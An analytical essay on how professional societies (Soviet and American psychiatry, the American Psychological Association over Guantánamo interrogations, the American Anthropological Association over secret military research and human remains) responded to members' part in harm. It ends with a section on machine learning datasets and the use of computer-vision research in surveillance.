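The prisoner counts suggest that glasnost was the main cause of change. Before 1986, the number of known political prisoners in psychiatric detention had stayed between 200 and 300 for many years, despite the censure and the Soviet society's departure. About 70 activists left the hospitals in 1986 and 1987, when the society was not trying to regain membership. Another 30 to 40 followed in 1988 and 1989, around the time of the American inspection. These counts include only known cases, and the arrests of the early 1980s had made cases harder to document, so a small change could have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

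The government also had reasons that had little to do with psychiatry. The release of political prisoners had become an obstacle to an agreement at the Helsinki review conference in Vienna, where governments were negotiating over human rights, and the Foreign Ministry wanted a better reputation. In a later report on China, Human Rights Watch attributed the admission in Athens to pressure from Soviet newspapers, the testimony of freed victims and the American delegation's report. Soviet psychiatrists hardly changed their minds. A British delegate told the assembly that Western doctors and Reshetov had drafted the statement without any Soviet psychiatrists in the room.

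The Soviet society's exclusion explains the admission of political abuse better than it explains the release of patients. A reforming government could have emptied the hospitals without admitting that psychiatrists had committed political abuse, and Soviet health officials clearly preferred to do so. Because the association could still refuse to readmit the society, it could ask for a confession and an inspection in exchange. The association may also have secured a few releases. The American team had found five men on its list to be sane, yet they were held for months more, and four of them were freed only at the time of the Athens congress.

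This kind of pressure works until the excluded society is readmitted. After the vote, the delegation told the Soviet press that readmission was a triumph and did not mention the conditions. A.S. Karpov, the Health Ministry's chief psychiatrist, claimed that the Americans had found nobody in hospital for political reasons. A week after the vote, another delegate faxed the association to ask for changes to the resolution, including "may have occurred" in place of "occurred". The association refused. Helsinki Watch concluded in 1990 that readmission had largely removed the incentive for reform.

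In April 2021, the association congratulated Anatoly Smulevich on his 90th birthday and praised his contribution to psychiatry. Van Voren, a campaigner against political psychiatry for almost 45 years, identifies Smulevich in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) as one of the main researchers behind the diagnosis that Soviet doctors used against dissidents.

### An ethics code and a task force

In August 2002 the American Psychological Association revised Standard 1.02 of its ethics code, which covers conflicts between ethics and law. Under the new wording, psychologists had to try to resolve such a conflict, but if they failed they could obey the "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority". The association understood this to include military orders. Critics called it the "Nuremberg defense", after the defendants who said they had only followed orders.

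Hoffman and colleagues, the lawyers whom the association later hired to investigate, found that the drafters mainly wanted to help therapists who faced a subpoena for a patient's records, not to do the military a favour. The drafters proposed the wording in October 2000, almost a year before the attacks of September 11. Pope (2011), in *Are the American Psychological Association's Detainee Interrogation Policies Ethical and Effective?*, argues that the date of a draft cannot explain why a council approved it after the attacks, since much of the Patriot Act also existed in draft before September 2001. Both points can be true. Whatever the standard's origin, by 2006 the army's policy for psychologists in interrogations cited it and told them to follow the law, regulations and policy if a conflict persisted.

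The association turned to interrogations directly after a November 2004 New York Times article on a leaked Red Cross document reported that psychologists at the Guantánamo Bay prison had been involved in coercion "tantamount to torture". The association's president appointed a task force on ethics and national security, with nine voting members and a nonvoting chair. The association's members and divisions nominated 111 people, about 70% from outside the military and government, but the selection committee gave six of the nine voting seats to psychologists who worked for the Defense Department.

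Russ Newman, a senior executive of the association, attended the task force's meetings and spoke forcefully at them. His wife, Debra Dunivin, was the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, and she had sent the association a list of preferred members that included most of those it chose. Nobody disclosed the conflict of interest.

The task force met for three days in June 2005. Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, drafted its report during the discussion. It allowed psychologists to advise on interrogations, barred them from torture and from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and told them to keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". That phrase came from a draft army policy by Morgan Banks, an army psychologist on the task force. Michael Wessells, a civilian member, wanted to define the forbidden conduct by the Geneva Conventions. The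 military members answered that they could not take a position stricter than American law.

The omission mattered because the Justice Department had already written memos that defined physical pain as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. A psychologist could therefore accept the ban on torture and still help with sleep deprivation or painful postures. The task force left out the first sentence of the ethics code's principles, that psychologists "take care to do no harm". Behnke promised Wessells a casebook with specific examples within six months. He produced a 30-page draft in 2011.

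The Council of Representatives, the association's elected governing body, would normally have debated the result at its next meeting, about six weeks later. Instead, the board declared an emergency, which the president described to the board as bad press, and adopted the guidelines by email within a week.

### The psychiatrists refuse

Steven Sharfstein, president of the American Psychiatric Association, visited Guantánamo in October 2005 with the psychologists' president, Ronald Levant. In Psychiatric News' *Report Details Psychology Association's Role In Interrogation*, Sharfstein recalled telling military officials afterwards that physicians' participation in interrogations was ethically problematic, while Levant held that psychologists could take part as long as there was no torture. By 2006 the psychiatrists and the American Medical Association had both formally ruled out participation,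 according to an article that Transcend reposted. The New York Times, which Pope quotes, described the psychiatrists' vote only as discouraging members from taking part.

In response to the vote, Pentagon officials said little more than two weeks later that they would try to use only psychologists to help interrogators plan their strategies. A Defense Department instruction of June 2006 formalized this. Physicians would ordinarily not do the job, but an assistant secretary could approve them if no qualified psychologist was available. William Winkenwerder, the official who issued the instruction, said that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the department's thinking.

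The psychiatrists thus changed their conduct as well as their wording, by keeping most of their own members out of interrogations. But they did not reduce the number of interrogations with professional help, because psychologists were willing to provide it. Hoffman and colleagues found that officials of the psychologists' association had wanted this result, because the Defense Department was one of the largest employers of psychologists and psychiatry was their main competitor.

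### The members' vote of 2008

Psychologists who opposed the policy spent years trying to change it from within. The Council passed resolutions in 2006 and 2007 that added restrictions, but these were unenforceable policy statements. Behnke offered to help the sponsors draft them and used the opportunity to soften the wording, after checking it with Banks. He also ghost-wrote letters of opposition for military psychologists.

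In 2008 the critics bypassed the Council and put a petition to the whole membership. Under its terms, psychologists could not work in places that held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, and the members passed it. Times Higher Education reported doubts at the time about whether the vote would end psychologists' involvement.

When the Council considered how to carry out the petition in February 2009, opponents got the word "unlawful" added to the resolution's title. The Defense Department had just certified that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions, so by its own account it ran no unlawful sites. Larry James, an army psychologist who had served at Guantánamo and sat on the Council, assured his colleagues that the resolution would have no practical effect. The added word let the Defense Department ignore the majority of members who had voted to change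 what psychologists did.

Complaints against individual psychologists also failed. The ethics office kept a case against John Leso, who was accused of designing interrogation procedures at Guantánamo, at the preliminary stage for six years and then closed it. In 2005 the office received a complaint against James Mitchell, a contractor who helped run the CIA's harsh interrogations. It found three people with that name on the membership list but did not check whether one of them was the contractor. One was, and he resigned nine months later with the complaint still pending.

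### The outside investigation

The board hired Hoffman in November 2014, after a book by the journalist James Risen renewed the allegations. Over nearly eight months, six lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and conducted over 200 interviews with 148 people. As private investigators, they could not compel testimony, and they had no security clearance. But the association gave them access to all its files, and its staff had kept many old emails.

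Hoffman and colleagues' central finding, based on the emails, was that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials, meaning that the two sides had secretly worked together to keep the association's ethics policy no stricter than the department wanted. For at least three years after the task force, Behnke regularly sought Banks's approval before he issued a statement, gave an interview or advised the association's leaders. He once helped Banks write a strong letter to the association's own president. Without the board's knowledge, he also taught ethics on the army's training course for psychologists who supported interrogations, for pay that went mostly to the association.

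The lawyers rejected several of the critics' other beliefs. They did not find that the officials knew of the CIA's interrogation programme or intended to support torture, but concluded that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. They also found no sign that the CIA had shaped the task force's conclusions, although this was a reasonable inference for the critics, who had seen only a CIA contractor's emails. These conclusions make the finding of collusion more credible, because an investigator who simply took the critics' side would be unlikely to reach them.

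The association acted quickly, ending Behnke's contract in July 2015 and announcing that its chief executive and his deputy would retire and its communications director would resign. Most psychologists could have read the task force's guidelines in 2005 and objected to them, but they would have needed the emails to show that the ethics office had been working with the Defense Department to prevent a stricter rule.

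### The ban and Guantánamo

In August 2015, about a month after the investigators delivered their report, the Council adopted the ban. Psychologists "shall not conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" a national security interrogation, according to the press release reproduced in APA Division 28's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015). They may not advise on conditions of confinement that could make such an interrogation easier. The ban covers even noncoercive interrogations (Roll Call, *APA Bans Psychologist Involvement in National Security Interrogations*, 2015). It also bars psychologists from treating detainees for the military at sites that the United Nations considers in breach of human rights law, including Guantánamo. Larry James cast the only vote against it, according to KPBS's *Psychology Group Votes To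 Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (2015).

The argument for so broad a rule is that psychologists had given interrogations legal cover simply by being there. Justice Department lawyers had approved the CIA's methods partly because health professionals were monitoring their use. Military psychologists counter that someone trained to notice when an interrogator is losing restraint can step in and prevent abuse. Both effects are possible, but psychologists can prevent abuse only if they recognise it. Ten years after the task force, Banks still told the investigators that sleep deprivation and some stress positions could be acceptable.

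Guantánamo provides the best evidence in either case that a society's rule changed conduct. On 15 July 2015, with the investigators' findings already public, the Pentagon said it had no plans to withdraw its psychologists, according to The Guardian's *Guantánamo Bay psychologists to remain despite APA torture fallout* (2015). In mid-December, after the Council had voted to adopt the rule, General John Kelly, whose command included the prison, ordered psychologists out of all work with detainees. The Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy* reported that his spokeswoman gave the ethics rules as the reason and said he would not risk psychologists' credentials. Many states use the association's code when they license psychologists. Anthropologists need no licence, so their association could make no comparable threat when it objected to members' work with the army.

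Six psychologists served at the prison at any one time that year. After the order, they stopped watching interviews with detainees and commenting on their behaviour, and they left the psychiatric unit and the programmes meant to help detainees socialise. They could still treat American troops.

The change was smaller than it sounds. The military said it no longer interrogated anyone at Guantánamo and held only interviews that detainees had requested. The CIA's harsh interrogation programme had been winding down since about 2004, and President Obama had ended it in 2009. The psychologists who left were therefore mostly providing mental health care, which psychiatrists, nurses and medical corpsmen took over. A similar ban in 2005 might have kept psychologists out of actual interrogations, though the military could have turned back to psychiatrists or used people with no licence to lose.

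The ban seems to have worked partly because commanders believed it could end psychologists' careers. Its legal force was less certain. The Council had adopted it as a resolution, and the association only later asked for comments on an amendment to the ethics code that would make it enforceable. In January 2016 the Defense Department asked the association to confirm that its position was "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate", according to the ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. If the association had agreed, the threat to licences would have been much weaker.

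The Council had known about the allegations of abuse for a decade and had passed several resolutions, but Behnke and his allies had weakened them. The investigation removed Behnke and discredited the assurances on which the old policy rested, but the Pentagon did not change its plans until the ban specified which work was forbidden. The members' 2008 petition had achieved little because its wording let the Defense Department decide whether it applied.

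### Disputes over the report and the ban

The Society for Military Psychology, the association's division for military psychologists, disputes the investigation's findings. On its site, *The Hoffman Report* collects the replies, including one by Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman. They called the investigators' work "a rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief" and objected that it left out Defense Department rules which, they said, already tightly restricted interrogations in 2005. The objection is serious because aligning the association's ethics with the department's rules was much less harmful if those rules were strict.

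The critics who had pressed for an inquiry replied, in another article that Transcend reposted, that abuses in Iraq and Afghanistan reportedly continued for years after 2005, and that the four had now conceded that government rules permitted abuses until at least December 2004. Even if the four are right about the later rules, that would not weaken the evidence of secrecy. The association told its members that its ethics policy was independent, but the emails show that it was not.

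The association handled the dispute badly. In April 2016 it rehired Hoffman to consider the objections to his own work, and in May former chairs of its ethics committee wrote to the board about the conflict of interest. Three years later the military division was still asking for a substantive response.

Banks, Dunivin and James also sued the association, Hoffman and his firm for defamation. The trial court dismissed the case under a District of Columbia law against suits that aim to silence public debate, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman*. A panel of the appeals court reversed the dismissal in September 2023 because it found that parts of the law exceeded the local council's powers. The full court reheard the case and upheld the law in November 2025, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act*. The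 appeal concerned the law's limits on the exchange of evidence before trial. No trial has tested whether the investigators' account is accurate.

The association has so far resisted pressure to loosen the ban. After Kelly's order, Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, made an "urgent request" to discuss the rule against treating detainees, and an association adviser told him the policy would not change. In a letter of January 2016, Carson argued that the ban could make it harder for the military to recruit and keep good psychologists. In August 2018 the Council blocked a resolution that would have let military psychologists treat detainees again. The British Psychological Society welcomed the decision in *BPS reaffirms opposition to use of psychological methods for torture* (2018). The resolution's supporters had a reasonable point, since the ban keeps psychologists away from interrogators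 but also deprives detainees of a kind of care. But according to reporting that Pope cites, military psychologists at Guantánamo had both treated detainees and advised on how to break them down, and a detainee would have had little reason to trust a therapist from the same command.

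## The American Anthropological Association and secret or military research

The American Anthropological Association neither licenses nor certifies its members, so it has little to threaten them with. For more than a century it has argued over members who work secretly for governments and armies. It has tried a censure, several codes of ethics, a grievance committee, two inquiries that its members later rejected, and a public condemnation of a military programme. Much of the record comes from the association's own committees, so it covers the association's decisions more fully than what anthropologists did afterwards.

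### The censure of Franz Boas

In December 1919 the magazine *The Nation* printed a letter from Franz Boas, a Columbia University professor and former president of the association. Boas claimed to have proof that anthropologists had spied abroad for the American government, and he thought it immoral for scientists to use their profession as cover. At its annual meeting ten days later, the association voted that his claim was "unjustified". It also removed him from its governing council and threatened to expel him, according to *The Committee on Ethics* by James Hill, who served on the association's ethics committee in 1980 and 1981. Hill knew of no other case in which the association had definitely punished a member.

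Members at the annual meeting voted to rescind the censure 85 years later, in December 2004, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Anthropologists Act to Revoke 1919 Censure of Franz Boas* (2004), and the whole membership confirmed the decision by ballot in June 2005. In the resolution, the American Anthropological Association's *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005), members also declared that the association had repudiated other anthropologists who acted as spies. That description was too favorable, given how the association had handled accusations over Thailand.

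### Project Camelot and Thailand

The association had no code of ethics until the 1960s. In 1965 a scandal broke over Project Camelot, a study of the conditions that could lead to internal war in Chile, which the US Army had commissioned from American University. The Defense Department cancelled it after public protests, and many unrelated research projects in Chile also had to stop. Hill points to later evidence that critics had exaggerated, and two later writers deny that the project involved any secret research.

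Ralph Beals, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, led an investigation for the association's board. His 1966 report supported the belief that government agencies were using anthropologists to gather intelligence. Many anthropologists feared that governments would use their findings to control or even kill the people they had studied. They also feared that a reputation for spying could close other countries to their fieldwork. In 1967 the association adopted its first ethics code, the Statement on Problems of Anthropological Research and Ethics.

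The code faced a test within three years. In March 1970 a student group opposed to the Vietnam War published documents stolen from a professor's unlocked files. The documents appeared to show that American specialists on Thailand, including anthropologists, were collecting data on tribal villages for agencies that wanted to keep the villages loyal to the Thai government. The accusers feared that officials would use the data to police or destroy disloyal villages. The specialists replied that none of their work was secret and that they had stayed close to the agencies to steer them away from harming villagers. Military psychologists later defended their presence at interrogations in much the same way.

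The chair of the association's new ethics committee and one colleague publicly condemned the specialists before telling them of the charges. The board reprimanded the two accusers and ordered the committee to stop collecting material on cases. In November 1970 the board appointed a separate committee under Margaret Mead, which reviewed 6,000 pages of documents. Mead's committee thought it "very likely" that American military and intelligence units had instigated clandestine work among Thais, but found no conclusive evidence. It cleared the association's civilian members of breaking the 1967 statement and blamed members of the ethics committee for making unfair accusations. At the 1971 annual meeting, members overwhelmingly rejected the report as a whitewash.

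Nobody lost membership over Thailand, but the dispute produced two texts. The Principles of Professional Responsibility, adopted in 1971, made the people whom anthropologists study their "paramount responsibility". A grievance procedure followed in 1973 to protect both the accused and the accusers. There is little sign that either text changed what the Thailand specialists did. They kept taking research money from the agencies for a time. The dispute was over by 1972, which Hill attributes essentially to the end of the war.

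### Giving up hearings

In peacetime the ethics committee received three to six cases a year, mostly about relations between colleagues, especially plagiarism. Hill judged it largely ineffective. Some of the people involved were not members, so the association had no authority over them. About 40% of the committee and of the board changed every year, and the committee did much of its work by post, so the parties had usually settled or dropped a dispute before the association acted. The association seldom had the means to prove misconduct, its officers disliked denouncing colleagues, and a public finding could lead to a lawsuit. Hill estimated that the committee had spent at least half its time revising its own code and procedures.

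Hill concluded that the association should stop acting as a court and teach instead. Anthropologists usually ask for advice before acting, when it can still prevent harm. He thought the committee should still hear complaints so that it could learn which problems members faced and use disguised cases to warn others. He also expected some parties to settle a dispute more readily once they knew the committee was discussing it.

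In the 1990s the association largely adopted this position. In 1995 a review commission led by the anthropologist James Peacock acknowledged the association's "inability" to conduct "a fair and legally defensible adjudication", as quoted in the American Anthropological Association's 2005 ballot text, *AAA Rescinds Acceptance of the El Dorado Report*. The same commission drafted the 1998 code, which made discussion and education its purpose and ruled out judging claims of unethical behaviour.

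The American Sociological Association does not license its members either, but it kept a complaints procedure that can end in loss of membership, as Peacock, Albro and colleagues (2007) noted in *Final Report* with apparent interest. A society without licences can therefore keep penalties if it accepts the cost and the legal risk. But the association keeps its proceedings and decisions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure changes anyone's conduct.

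### The Yanomami inquiry

Two years after the association stopped judging its members, it faced a public demand to do so. In *Darkness in El Dorado* (2000), the journalist Patrick Tierney accused researchers of repeatedly harming the Yanomami, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, and in some cases causing deaths, according to Inside Higher Ed. His main targets were the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon and the geneticist James Neel, who had died. Louise Lamphere, the association's president, acknowledged that the code prevented a formal investigation, so a task force held an "inquiry" instead. It nevertheless found that the two men had psychologically damaged the Yanomami and that Chagnon had broken specific provisions of the code. The board accepted the task force's report in May 2002.

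In June 2005 members voted 846 to 338 to withdraw that acceptance. The resolution's sponsors objected to how the association had handled the charges and took no position on whether they were true. They complained that the task force had set no standard of evidence and had given Chagnon and Neel no proper representation. Months before it finished, two of its members had posted statements online that assumed the men's guilt. Another member was a friend and former student of Terence Turner, whose memo with a colleague had prompted the inquiry. The few Yanomami it interviewed had been children at the time of the events. In September the board also rescinded its acceptance, which the American Anthropological Association (2005) presented as taking responsibility for what some members saw as a poorly conceived inquiry.

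The resolution was written to win a vote, and its account of the task force is one-sided, but its central objection is hard to answer. The association had promised not to judge its members, then published findings against two named people, one of them dead. The 1973 rules were meant to guarantee due process in such cases. After giving them up, the association had no agreed way to respond to a scandal it could not ignore.

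### The Human Terrain System

After the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, American security agencies wanted to hire anthropologists, and the association had to decide whether its newsletter should carry their job advertisements. In November 2005 the board authorised a commission on the subject, again under Peacock. Its members included David Price, a historian of anthropologists' dealings with the military, and Kerry Fosher, who worked for Marine Corps intelligence. They interviewed anthropologists who taught at military colleges, studied military organisations from the inside or trained soldiers before deployment, and found few special problems in much of this work. They argued most over the then hypothetical case of an anthropologist doing fieldwork among local people to support military operations.

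The Army soon made the case real. The Human Terrain System, which began in 2006, placed civilian social scientists with combat units to advise commanders about the local population. It started with five teams, three in Iraq and two in Afghanistan, according to a briefing by the Human Terrain System (2011). On 31 October 2007 the board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) objected to the programme on five grounds:

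- Anthropologists in a war zone cannot always distinguish themselves from soldiers, so they cannot reliably disclose who they are and what they are doing.
- Their duties to their military unit may conflict with their duty not to harm the people they study.
- People in a war zone can hardly refuse an interview freely, which undermines informed consent.
- Commanders could use the information to choose targets.
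- By linking anthropology with American military operations, the programme could endanger other anthropologists and the people they study.

The board expressed its "disapproval" and called the programme "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise". It did not forbid members to join, and after 1998 it had no procedure for punishing those who did. It also conceded that its commission had not studied the programme systematically.

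The commission reported four days later and took a more cautious line on military work in general. Peacock and colleagues neither opposed nor encouraged such work, though they thought some kinds would violate the code and should be repudiated. They proposed counselling for members considering a job with the military and a panel to vet advertisements.

In December 2009 the commission published a separate study of the Human Terrain System. Circling the Lion's Den (2009) reported that it called the programme's growing place in the military a "source of concern". The website of the documentary film Human Terrain quotes the commission's advice that the association should stress to job seekers the programme's "incompatibility" with the discipline's ethics and practice. This advice suited the association's powers better than the 2007 statement did, because it addressed people who had not yet accepted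 the job.

The association did not stop the programme. By October 2009 the armed services committees of both houses of Congress supported it, and one encouraged the Pentagon to send teams to the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Africa, as CounterPunch's *Congress Rewards Failure, Puts Personnel in Harms Way* (2009) complained. The Army ended the programme in 2014, when American troops were leaving Afghanistan. The withdrawal explains the closure better than the association's statement from seven years earlier does. The programme also had opponents inside the military, including Connable, a Marine Corps major, who argued in *All our eggs in a broken basket* (2009) that it was undermining the armed forces' own work on cultural knowledge.

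Few of the social scientists on the teams were anthropologists. The statement may have discouraged some from applying, but many would have stayed away anyway, because the profession had distrusted such work since Vietnam. The Army could also hire from other disciplines, so the anthropologists' refusal, like that of the psychiatrists who withdrew from interrogations, did more to change who did the work than to stop it.

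It is also hard to establish how much harm the teams did or prevented. *Social Science*, a story from the military's news service DVIDS, followed a team in southern Iraq whose mission was to reduce conflict between soldiers and civilians. It disputes the association's objection and reports no sign that the team bargained with Iraqis or threatened them. But a visit with reporters present is a poor test of whether people felt free to refuse. The critics had weaknesses too. Pierce and Kerr (2012) pointed out that most discussions of the programme, even those that aimed at balance, relied on people who had never worked in it.

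### New rules on secrecy

At the 2007 annual meeting, members passed Terence Turner's motion to restore the sections on secrecy from the 1971 code. The motion was only advisory because it had missed the deadline for a binding vote. Most of the working group that considered it objected that the old wording allowed no exceptions. For example, an archaeologist might hide a site's location from looters, or a researcher might conceal where a threatened species lives.

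The board proposed narrower changes instead, and members adopted them in 2009. Under the new code, clandestine research was "a clear violation of research ethics", and anthropologists were not to withhold results from the people they had studied while sharing them with others, except in limited circumstances such as protecting those people's safety or privacy. Much of the resistance came from outside the military. Price told Keller (2008) in an interview, *The Ethics of a Code for Anthropologists*, that anthropologists who worked for companies feared the rules would limit their work with confidential business data.

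In a full rewrite of its code, the American Anthropological Association (2012) addressed "compartmented" research, in which a researcher works for a third party without knowing or controlling essentials such as the project's goals or sponsors. A researcher in that position cannot explain the risks to participants, so participants cannot give informed consent. The association calls such work "ethically problematic" but does not ban it. In notes to the code, it advises anthropologists to read an employment contract before signing and to try to negotiate unacceptable terms, while warning that the employer need not agree. The association again declined to judge complaints.

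### What a code without penalties can do

A scientific society's statement may settle opinion within its profession. The anthropologist cmenzies (2009) wrote in *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association* that by the 2009 meeting the Human Terrain System had become less of an issue, and that most anthropologists seemed to agree it raised serious ethical problems. This is one participant's impression, and the agreement could as easily have come from opposition to the Iraq war as from the association's statement.

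Price told Keller that a stricter code could also help anthropologists renegotiate with employers who restrict publication. Price himself had done applied work on terms that let the people he studied read his reports. His argument is plausible where an employer specifically needs an anthropologist, but weaker where a political scientist could do the job.

Stigma may deter military work less than it appears to. Military staff told Peacock's commission that a small but significant share of their academic consultants asked for their help to be kept secret. If those consultants feared their colleagues' disapproval, it had led them to hide the work rather than give it up. That is a bad result for a profession whose main complaint is secrecy, because colleagues cannot question work they do not know about, and newcomers considering similar jobs cannot ask these consultants for advice.

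A society can influence hiring more directly through its own publications. In 1983 the Latin American Studies Association stopped accepting job advertisements from any country's military or intelligence agencies. The ban did not require a hearing or proof of misconduct, and anyone could check whether the association kept to it. It probably had little effect on recruitment, because agencies could advertise elsewhere.

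The case for education is strongest when people do wrong because they did not foresee a problem. A student who has never thought about how a police force might use her field notes can learn to leave out names. Machine learning conferences, which describe their ethics review as educational, rely on similar reasoning. Education helps less when people know the rule and believe they are reducing harm, as the Thailand specialists did.

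Peacock and colleagues mentioned the American Psychological Association as a possible model because it encouraged psychologists to consult others about dilemmas, though they added that this approach had shortcomings. The value of consultation depends on the adviser's independence, and at the time that association's ethics director was regularly clearing his advice with an army psychologist.

### Ethics and politics

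The debate over the Human Terrain System also raised the objection that ethics language turns a political question into a technical one. In principle, the Army could have met several of the board's five grounds with better rules, such as requiring distinctive clothing for the social scientists and banning them from giving their notes to anyone who chose targets. An anthropologist who thought the occupation of Iraq unjust would still have objected. The board apparently shared some of this unease, since its closing passage described the war as "widely recognized as a denial of human rights". But its formal grounds concerned consent, disclosure and safety, and did not address whether an anthropologist should help to fight that war.

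Peacock and colleagues defended separating ethical principles from political positions by pointing to the association's history. Anthropologists served willingly in the Second World War and condemned such service during Vietnam, and the commission did not want the standard for ethical work to change with each war's popularity. The argument holds for rules about how anthropologists treat the people they study, since a villager needs protection from a deceptive interviewer whichever side is in the right. But a rule about interviews cannot determine whether anthropologists should help an army, and the 2012 code deliberately leaves that question out because it makes the same separation.

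Members have therefore made political decisions by another route, voting 2,016 to 835 in 2023 to boycott Israeli academic institutions, on a turnout of 37%, according to Inside Higher Ed. By late 2025 the association had left explicitly political statements to its specialist sections. The American Anthropological Association's *2025 Business Meeting* (2025) papers describe a new charter under which its Anthropology Advocacy Council would be "essentially an ethics board" for the association's own decisions, with no executive power.

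### Human remains and the return of penalties

The association's most recent reckoning concerns the human remains that anthropologists and museums collected, many of them taken from graves without permission. American institutions still hold the remains of more than 100,000 Native Americans, according to William & Mary, the university of one of the researchers involved. In November 2021 the association apologised for the field's treatment of Indigenous communities. Scientific American's *Anthropology Association Apologizes to Native Americans for the Field’s Legacy of Harm* quotes Akhil Gupta, the president who issued the apology, as saying that all the criticism of it had come from non-Native anthropologists who felt that it tarnished their work. Angelo Baca, a Hopi and Diné anthropologist, thought it was too early to know whether the apology would bring substantive change.

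In 1989, the inherited collections of the National Museum of the American Indian included about 1,000 Native American remains. Federal laws passed in 1989 and 1990 required the return of such remains to tribes, and as a result the museum now holds fewer than 200. No comparable federal law covers the remains of African Americans or of tribes that the government does not recognise.

In 2022 the association set up a commission to propose standards of its own. It reported in June 2026, after listening sessions with communities in several countries. *Final Report* (Agarwal, Blakey and colleagues, 2026) recommends that members sign an ethics pledge every year and that the association's journals publish research on human remains only with confirmation that descendants consented. It also recommends that an ethics committee rule on complaints and that members who wilfully disregard the principles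 face censure or loss of membership. If the board adopted all this, it would reverse the 1990s decision to stop judging members.

The commission's evidence that members want such a reversal is weak. Only 150 people answered its questionnaire, out of a membership of several thousand. They strongly supported an apology, but biological anthropologists and archaeologists, who do most of the work with remains, were less willing to make amends than cultural and linguistic anthropologists. The questionnaire asked about censure and loss of membership, but it described the proposed ethics service as a source of consultation and did not mention that a committee would judge complaints. Some cultural anthropologists doubted the value of "institutionalizing morality", and one bioarchaeologist wondered whether an apology would mainly make anthropologists feel better.

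Another respondent feared that colleagues who disagreed would cancel their membership and move to the separate associations for biological anthropology and archaeology. The risk is real, since the association's membership fell from more than 10,000 before the pandemic to 7,832 in September 2025. The threat of expulsion also does not deter members who are ready to leave. The respondent proposed pressing the other associations to adopt the same principles.

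Journals may be a better place to start. At a meeting of biological anthropologists in 2024, several people in the audience said researchers still published old data on remains, often relying on permissions that are now questionable. Commission members shared the concern but noted that nearly all the field's major journals no longer accepted such data and asked for consent by current standards. A journal can enforce such a policy by asking to see the permission, and the policy would also cover authors who had left the association.

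## What the record shows about machine learning's own part in harm

Machine learning researchers, too, have often used data from living people without asking for their consent, including photographs copied from the web and video of students walking to class. A reckoning in the field would have to cover such datasets, the surveillance systems that companies and police forces built on published methods, and the research that armed forces paid for.

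The evidence about machine learning is easier to get than the closed patient files and private emails behind the earlier reckonings. Authors usually name the datasets they used, patents cite papers, and the US Defense Department publishes its calls for research proposals, so outsiders could start investigating without anyone's permission. But public documents rarely show whether a police force or an army used a particular result.

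### From papers to patents

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues, traces how surveillance technology draws on research in computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images and video. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The number of papers linked to later surveillance patents rose fivefold, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works. Its announcement ranks Microsoft first among the institutions "producing the most surveillance", followed by Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

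For an earlier version of the study, the researchers also annotated by hand 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them, 404 Media reported in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. In the published sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Many authors called people "objects", which makes it harder for a reader to notice that a method is for watching people.

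A patent that cites a paper shows that the applicant or the patent examiner thought the paper relevant to the invention. That is good evidence that the research is useful for the purpose the patent describes, but it does not show that anyone built the invention, sold it to the police or used it on a particular person. Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. Patent citations can also miss real uses, because a company can use a technique from a paper without patenting anything, and security agencies have reasons to keep their systems secret.

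The number of papers linked to surveillance patents could rise simply because the field published more papers, so a rise in their share would be stronger evidence. The 90% figure covers research that extracts data about humans, which includes detecting pedestrians for driverless cars. It therefore shows how much of the field is concerned with people, not how much of it is harmful. Birhane draws a stronger conclusion, that surveillance in the field is "pervasive and normalised". Much of the disagreement is over whether a method that makes surveillance easier counts as part of the harm before anyone has used it.

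### Three withdrawn datasets

Datasets provide more direct evidence, because researchers normally name the ones they use. In March 2014, researchers at Duke University recorded their campus with eight cameras for 85 minutes each, when they knew students would be changing classes. They made the video into DukeMTMC, a dataset of more than 2 million frames showing around 2,000 people, and published it in 2016 for testing software that follows people from one camera to another. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019).

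Before the work started, the university's review board approved recording in a defined indoor space, with access to the data only on request. But the researchers recorded outdoors and put the data on a public website. The board learned of this from press reports and investigated, and the site went offline in April 2019.

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help train systems that could recognise a million celebrities. They had scraped about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people from the web without asking them. They interpreted "celebrity" broadly enough to include 798 people described as journalists, according to Adam Harvey, whose Megapixels project with Jules LaPlace exposed both this dataset and Duke's. The dataset also included critics of surveillance such as the filmmaker Laura Poitras, as Harvey (2021) notes in *Microsoft Celeb*. Microsoft took the dataset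 down days after the Financial Times reported on who was using it. The company said "the research challenge is over", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*.

The third dataset, Tiny Images, was older. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built it at MIT to explore how much people and software could recognise in pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels (*Tiny images*, 2007). To collect the pictures, they entered more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, into image search engines (Silicon Republic, *80m images used to train AI pulled*). Some of the nouns were slurs, so the dataset contained photographs of Black people and of women labelled with those slurs.

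Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, who later co-led the patent study, documented this in 2020. The dataset's creators apologised, withdrew it, and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. They said they could not repair it because it had 80 million pictures, many too small for a person to judge by eye. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprints their statement.

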